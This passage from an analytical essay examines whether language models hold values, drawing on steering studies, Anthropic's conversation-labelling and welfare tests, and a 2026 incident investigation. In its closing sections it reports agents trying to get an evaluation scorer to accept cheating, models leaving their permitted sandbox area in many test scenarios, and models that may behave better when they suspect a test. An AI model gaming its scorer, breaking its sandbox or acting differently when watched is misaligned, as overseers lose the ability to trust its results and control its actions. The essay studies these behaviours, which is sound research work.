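| Pain–pleasure direction (Bianco and Shiller) | Partly | Not tested | Mainly with large pushes |
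| Value axis (Jiang and colleagues) | Not tested directly | Somewhat, after training | Alters persistence, not choice |

### Valuing something or predicting who would

Gemma's vector passes all three tests, but it might still encode what a character described in the prompt would choose. A network that predicts text about people has to keep track of what they like. If the prompt says "you hate cheese", the network has to give the cheese task a low score to predict the next choice well, and changing the score will change the prediction. Similarly, if we convince a forecaster that a voter likes lower taxes, she will change her forecast of his vote, even if she doesn't care who wins.

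To tell these apart, we need to separate the character described from the one choosing. Suppose a prompt describes Tom, who loves cheese and hates mathematics. In one version, the model is asked which of two tasks Tom would pick. In the other, it is asked to pick one to do itself. The question must come before the tasks, because a network's activity at each token depends only on the text up to that point.

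If the vector tracks Tom's tastes when the question is about Tom, and steering changes that answer just as strongly, the vector probably encodes the likely choice of whoever the question is about. If it still tracks the assistant's preferences, and steering affects only what the assistant picks for itself, it is more closely tied to the system's own choices. Gilg and colleagues' persona prompts addressed the model directly (for example, "You are Damien Kross"), so the character described was also the one choosing.

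Someone who thinks of the assistant as a role could accept the second result and say that the assistant is just the character currently acting. But if the vector also guided what the system does, calling the assistant a role would make little practical difference. We could test this by steering with the vector on the name of the cause in Zhou and Ackerman's essay task. If steering made the model pick flood relief more often but did not make it write better essays for that cause, the vector would control answers about preferences without supplying a motive.

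Base models would be especially useful here because they have no default assistant, but researchers have hardly studied them in this way. All the steering results in the table come from post-trained models. Lu and colleagues suspect that their common dimension emerges in pretraining, but leave base models to future work. Jiang and colleagues compared a base model with a post-trained one on 55,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. In the post-trained model, narrowly specified requests, such as extracting a figure from a text, scored high on the value axis, while politically sensitive ones, such as "is Taiwan China?", scored low. The base model didn't show this pattern. Post-training seems to have changed which requests the model is confident about, but the comparison doesn't show whether it also created the axis.

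A fuller study would look for a preference vector in a base model and use it to steer the choices of characters in the model's stories. If the same vector also controlled the assistant's choices after post-training, the most likely explanation would be that the assistant inherited a mechanism for predicting what characters want. If the base model had no such vector, post-training must have built something new.

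## Observation of deployed models

In preference experiments, researchers write the prompts, and a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than their recent predecessors. In Anthropic's view, test results are therefore a less certain guide to what the two models will do once people are using them. Records of ordinary conversations largely avoid this problem, and they also show which values come up when nobody has chosen the options in advance.

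### Labelling the values in conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) started with a random sample of 700,000 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from 18 to 25 February 2025. About nine in ten were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. A language model filtered out conversations in which Claude's replies relied mainly on facts, leaving 308,210 (44%) that called for interpretation. Human reviewers checked a sample of these filtering decisions and found 94% accurate.

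Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read the conversations and wrote short labels for the values it found in the replies. For example, if a user complained that a job didn't match its description and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". It recorded users' values only when they stated them outright. Reviewers judged that the labels represented the conversations accurately 98.8% of the time.

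Claude's replies received 3,307 different labels, with about four per conversation. The most common were "helpfulness" (in 23.4% of conversations), "professionalism" (22.9%) and "transparency" (17.4%). Three quarters of the labels each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. Some rare labels, such as "dominance" and "amorality", helped the researchers find conversations where users had possibly got round Claude's safeguards. An experiment with a fixed list of values would probably have missed these.

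The labels shifted with the subject. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "human agency" in discussions of the ethics of technology. To find such links, Huang and colleagues compared how often a label and a type of task occurred together (O) with how often they would do so if they were unrelated (E):

r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q))

Here p is the share of the data with that label, and q is the share with that task. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 labels are "healthy boundaries" and 2,000 come from relationship advice. If the label and task were unrelated, we would expect 10 labels to fit both descriptions. If 40 do, r is 9.6, well above the 4.33 the researchers required.

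They also treat a higher r as a stronger association, so that "historical accuracy" is linked more strongly to controversial history (24.55) than "creative collaboration" is to writing science fiction (20.73). A high r is good evidence that a shift isn't due to chance, but it is a poor measure of the shift's size because r also grows with the amount of data. Ten times as many labels in the same proportions would raise the r for "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice from 9.6 to about 30, although the association would be no stronger.

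Such shifts don't count against Claude having stable values. A doctor who cares about her patients will recommend rest to one and exercise to another.

### Supporting and resisting users

Another prompt classified how Claude responded to the user's values. Claude supported them in 43% of conversations, acknowledged them neutrally in 10%, reframed them in 7% and resisted them in 5%. In the rest, the user expressed no clear values. Among conversations where the user did, Claude supported those values about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve.

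Reframing was typical of conversations about mental health and relationships, where a user might talk about self-improvement and Claude would respond with emotional validation. Claude mostly showed strong resistance when users asked for harmful, explicit or unethical content. It expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of supportive responses and 1.2% of strongly resistant ones. Huang and colleagues leave open whether repeating a user's values is a suitable response or flattery.

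Claude's refusals are better evidence of its priorities than the overall counts are. "Helpfulness" is its most common label, but when it refused requests, it cited values such as harm prevention. This is some evidence that Claude ranks those values above helpfulness. It is weaker evidence that Claude endorses them, because Anthropic trains it to refuse such requests. We would learn more from a case that the training didn't cover, especially if applying the same standard there meant giving up something Claude would otherwise do.

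### What a label establishes

Huang and colleagues define a value as a normative consideration that appears to influence a response. They judge this from the text and make no claim about what is inside the model. Their definition is close to a selection criterion, or at least to an outsider's description of one. The 98.8% figure shows that the labels suit the text, but it doesn't show that anything matching those labels produced the text. "Clarity" and "thoroughness" would also suit a good cookbook, even though a cookbook has no desires.

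The labelling model found values in all but 1.4% of conversations. Claude's replies may express values that often, or a model told to look for values may find them in almost any text. Running the labelling model on text from a base model, or on form letters from a bank, would be one way to check. If it also found four values in each of those, the counts for Claude would be weaker evidence that its replies express values.

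The wording of the labelling prompts also seems to affect the results. With one prompt, the labelling model found no user values in 54.9% of conversations. With the prompt for classifying Claude's responses, it found no user values for Claude to respond to in only about 36%. The first prompt covered only values that users had stated explicitly, which probably explains much of the difference. Huang and colleagues also warn that a Claude model may be predisposed to see helpfulness in another Claude model's replies.

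The labels are still good evidence of what advice people get. If Claude regularly recommends setting boundaries to people with relationship problems, the advice may affect their relationships whether or not Claude cares about boundaries.

### A developer's tests of its own models

Anthropic publishes a long report called a system card with each major model, and recent cards include a chapter on the model's welfare. In April 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that no other AI lab attempted this. The published results therefore come only from Anthropic's reports on its own models.

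The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test of task preferences. *Task Preferences*, an online summary by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic had models choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 synthetic tasks. In every model, the strongest predictors of preference were ratings of how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Mythos Preview's preferences had the highest correlation with difficulty. It was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more agency, meaning complex tasks it could explore on its own.

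Anthropic trains its models to be helpful and harmless, so it isn't surprising that they choose helpful, harmless tasks. Their preference for difficult tasks is more interesting, because a model that avoided work would choose easier tasks. But these are stated choices. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models' choices between outcomes barely predicted how well they wrote, and a model that picks hard tasks might likewise put no more effort into them than into easy ones.

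Anthropic also used emotion probes similar to those in its study of emotion concepts. *Model Welfare*, by hugobowne, reports that the probe readings correlated with the preferences Mythos Preview expressed. Anthropic is slightly more confident in the results partly because of this correlation, and partly because the model's answers were less formulaic and it was harder to nudge. According to hugobowne's *Section 5*, Anthropic's overall judgement is that Mythos Preview is probably the most psychologically settled model it has trained. The correlation suggests that the stated preferences are connected to something in the network, but "settled" could also describe a model that has learned to sound calm.

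Later results show how much such answers depend on context. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reports that Opus 5, released in July 2026, put the chance that it is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally) at 41%, compared with 24% for Mythos. After Anthropic gave it a draft of the system card and extensive internal documents, its estimate fell to between 15% and 35%. A person might also change her mind after reading new material, so the drop doesn't prove that the first answer was meaningless. thezvi calls giving the model these documents stacking the deck, and suspects that Opus 5 did well on its welfare tests mainly because it is "the best test taker".

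In *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, thezvi writes that Mythos Preview was the first model to tell Anthropic's welfare team that its assessments could not be trusted. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi writes that the welfare chapter for Mythos 5.2, the newest of these models, held few surprises.

### What Anthropic means by "values"

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour it intends for Claude. In the January 2026 text, Anthropic says it wants Claude to have "good values" in the way that a person can have good personal values while being extremely good at her job, which sounds like endorsed values. Huang and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used "values" for considerations that a reader can find in a reply. "Claude's values" can therefore mean what Anthropic hopes for or what Claude's text displays, and Anthropic acknowledges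 that Claude's behaviour may not live up to the document.

Claude's statements about its values are also hard to interpret. When it says that it cares about honesty, it may be partly repeating a document it was trained on. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite this document, a long description of its core values, before Anthropic had published it. Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of the training.

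hugobowne's *Claude's Constitution* reports that Anthropic has also asked four models, 25 times each, whether they endorse the constitution. A "yes" from a model trained on the document is weak evidence of endorsement. It would be more convincing if a model objected to a particular passage, kept the objection across separate conversations, and acted on it when the passage was relevant.

### Actions that nobody requested

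In 2026, agent systems from OpenAI and Anthropic took harmful actions that nobody had requested. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation of one incident, which took place while OpenAI was evaluating its agents. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents were trying to get the evaluation's scorer to accept cheating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says their apparent motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

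*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, repeats a critic's account of a letter in which Anthropic at first blamed its own incidents on a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a statement it later walked back. A misconfiguration can explain how an agent was able to do something, but it doesn't explain why the agent tried.

The agents may have had a goal of their own, or they may have taken an assigned task much too far. Or they may have been following a habit from training, whether or not it was useful. These explanations predict different behaviour if we change the situation.

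| Change | Goal of its own | Assigned task taken too far | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | Continues if the action still serves the goal | Stops | May continue |
| Assign a task that the action can't help with | Still does it if it serves the goal | Doesn't do it | Does it if the setting looks familiar |
| Block the action | Looks for another way | Looks for another way | Repeats it or gives up |

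The training history would help too. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether it emerged suddenly. Evidence that training had rewarded similar actions would make it more likely that the misbehaviour was a habit. But reward can also give a system a goal, so we would still need tests like those in the table.

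The best explanation for the OpenAI agents' behavior seems to be that they took their task too far. The scorer decided whether they had succeeded, so their interest in it suggests that they were trying to succeed in the evaluation, not pursuing an unrelated goal. But they seem to have wanted the score more than a genuine solution. Training might have given them a general goal of scoring well, which they would bring to any scored task. We could test this by giving the same agents useful work that nobody will score. An agent that cares only about scores might do the work carelessly or look for a scorer.

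According to noze, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. If all the agents had the same goal or habit, we would need to explain why the other 500 or so stayed out. Some of them may never have had the opportunity, so their absence isn't strong evidence against a shared goal or a shared habit.

Comparing successive models shows that training affects behavior, but not what training changed in the model. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by going outside its permitted area. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 went outside it in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Training may have removed a goal, broken a habit or taught the model the limits of an assigned task. It may also have taught the model to behave well when it suspects a test, and Mythos 5.2 suspects one more often than its predecessors.

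### Missing comparisons

Real events have no control condition, so we can't see what the OpenAI agents would have done in the same week with clearer instructions or no scorer. The Claude.ai conversations have a milder form of this problem. People who want relationship advice differ from people who want marketing copy, and they write differently, so some of the shift in Claude's values may be a response to the person and not to the subject.

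Known incidents are also a selected sample, because investigators study agents that caused damage. They are unlikely to report on an agent that noticed the same opportunity and ignored it, or one that spent an hour on something pointless but harmless. So we can't infer from the known cases how common unrequested actions are, or whether they usually serve any particular goal.

Investigators infer motives partly from what agents write, but noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined in the OpenAI case were spoofed. Genuine text can also mislead. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether five models showed consideration for other AI systems. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support another agent that expressed distress. The researchers call this "apparent" regard because behaviour that fits a concern for others doesn't show that the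 concern caused it.

An agent that writes "I need to understand the scorer" may be giving its reason for what it does next, or writing what an agent in that position would plausibly write. We could replace the sentence with a different reason and see whether the next action changes. If it did, we would know that the sentence affects the action, but not why the agent wrote it.
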